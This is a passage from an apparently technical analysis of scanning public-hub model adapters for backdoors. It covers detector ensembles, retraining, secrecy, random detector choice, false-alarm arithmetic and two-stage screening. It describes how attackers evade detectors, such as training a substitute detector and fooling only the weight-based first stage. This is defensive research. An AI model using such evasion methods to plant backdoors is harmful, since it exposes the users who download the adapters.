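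Combining detectors gave mixed results. Reese and colleagues used two methods to merge the scores of the best detectors in each of nine rounds. On the main test models, one of the combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds, but on held-out models this happened in only five. The combinations' error scores also changed more between the two sets of models, by 51 and 60 per cent on average, compared with 14 per cent for the best individual detectors. One likely reason is that the detectors tended to agree with each other, even when they were wrong.

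In another analysis, the organisers found that combining detectors from different teams reduced errors more than combining detectors from a single team. They measured errors with a score on which lower is better and constant guessing gets 0.69. For one image round, a combination of five detectors from three teams scored 0.149 on held-out models, while single-team combinations scored between 0.233 and 0.380. Combining all 17 available detectors gave 0.148, so the other 12 added almost nothing.

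### Retraining, secrecy and random choice

Retraining a detector on evasive examples recovered much of the lost performance in the image and speech experiments, but an attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector. No published study appears to have retrained an adapter detector this way and then let the attacker try again. Defenders can attack their own detector to generate training examples instead of waiting for evasive uploads, but this prepares it only for the kinds of evasion they thought of. The training may also make the detector worse at its ordinary detection task, as happened when Z-PEFT trained on a wider mixture of attacks.

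Keeping a detector secret makes it harder for an attacker to check a file before uploading it, but keeping only the trained parameters secret doesn't help much. Sahabandu and colleagues assume in their later paper that the attacker can train a substitute, and with a substitute trained on the same adapters as PEFTGuard, the strongest attacks got every adapter past it. A defender would probably have to keep some of its training adapters or measurements secret as well. The sensitivity that Reese and colleagues found might then be useful, because two detectors with slightly different settings would disagree about borderline files, making the attacker's copy a less reliable guide. However, the same sensitivity would cause errors on clean adapters.

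Suppose secrecy works well enough for the hub to catch 95 per cent of an attacker's evasive files. If the attacker can upload as many as they like, they will need 20 attempts on average to get one through. That isn't much of an obstacle if new accounts are free. But the 19 failures give the hub examples to train on, and may help it link the accounts.

Choosing a detector at random also stops the attacker from preparing for it. In the example with two hiding places, a defender who checks one at random catches the backdoor half the time, wherever the attacker puts it. If the hub scans the file five times and chooses at random each time, the backdoor has a 3 per cent chance of escaping every scan.

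Choosing between two detectors at random works only if hiding from one exposes the backdoor to the other. If the attacker can make a file that passes both, random choice achieves nothing. Running both detectors on every file is better if the hub has enough compute and can tolerate the extra false alarms. Weight-based detectors need little enough compute for the hub to do this. Random choice makes more sense for tests that run the model many times.

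### What a detection rate means on a public hub

If a hub has 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are backdoored, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent will flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The table shows how the results change if evasion cuts the detection rate from 95 to 33 per cent, and if the false positive rate is higher than the hub's operators believe.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Backdoors missed |
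|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 1,094 | 8.7% | 5 |
| 33% | 1% | 33 | 1,032 | 3.2% | 67 |
| 95% | 5.8% | 95 | 5,889 | 1.6% | 5 |

Even when attackers don't try to evade the detector, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The hub therefore needs a second check before it deletes anything the detector flags.

Evasion reduces the total number of alarms by only 6 per cent, because nearly all of them come from clean adapters. A hub that monitored the number of alarms would probably not notice that its detector had stopped catching most backdoors. But users would lose most of the protection. Before the scan, one adapter in 1,000 is backdoored. Among adapters that pass the scan, about one in 20,000 is backdoored if the detector works as advertised, and about one in 1,500 after evasion.

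The bottom row uses a false positive rate of 5.8 per cent, which is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for a detector that raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters. If a detector's true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 50 such tests is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when f is 5.8 per cent.

### Combining weights and behaviour

Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then searching the suspicious models for a trigger. Suppose the second check catches 90 per cent of the backdoored adapters it receives and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones. Of the 1,094 adapters that the weight detector flagged, the second check would flag about 86 backdoored ones and 20 clean ones, so about four in five of the final alarms would be correct.

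The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic. In nine TrojAI rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Reese and colleagues think that some clean models learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors. An adapter with such a shortcut might look suspicious in both its weights and its behaviour.

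A two-stage system also misses every backdoored adapter that its first stage misses. If evasion cuts the weight detector's catch to 33 of 100 backdoored adapters, the second check never receives the other 67 and confirms only about 30. An attacker therefore only has to fool the weight detector to get past the system.

The hub could close this gap by running both checks on every adapter and flagging any that fails either one. An attacker would then have to make the weights look ordinary and also keep the backdoor from showing in the tests. An extra measurement can't reduce the distance between the groups, and so can't lower the ceiling, because the defender is free to ignore it. But the two checks' false positive rates add up, to as much as 3 per cent in this example, and testing behaviour takes a lot of compute. Lelle's test runs the model 1,260 times per adapter, or 126 million times for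 the whole hub, compared with about 1.4 million for the 1,094 flagged adapters.

A compromise that takes less work is to test the behaviour of flagged adapters and of the most popular ones, even if the weight detector did not flag them. Testing the top 1 per cent, which accounted for 30 per cent of downloads in Kliukovkin's census, would roughly double the work in the second stage. An adapter that evaded the weight detector would then undergo the behavioural test once it became popular, which is also when it could do the most harm.
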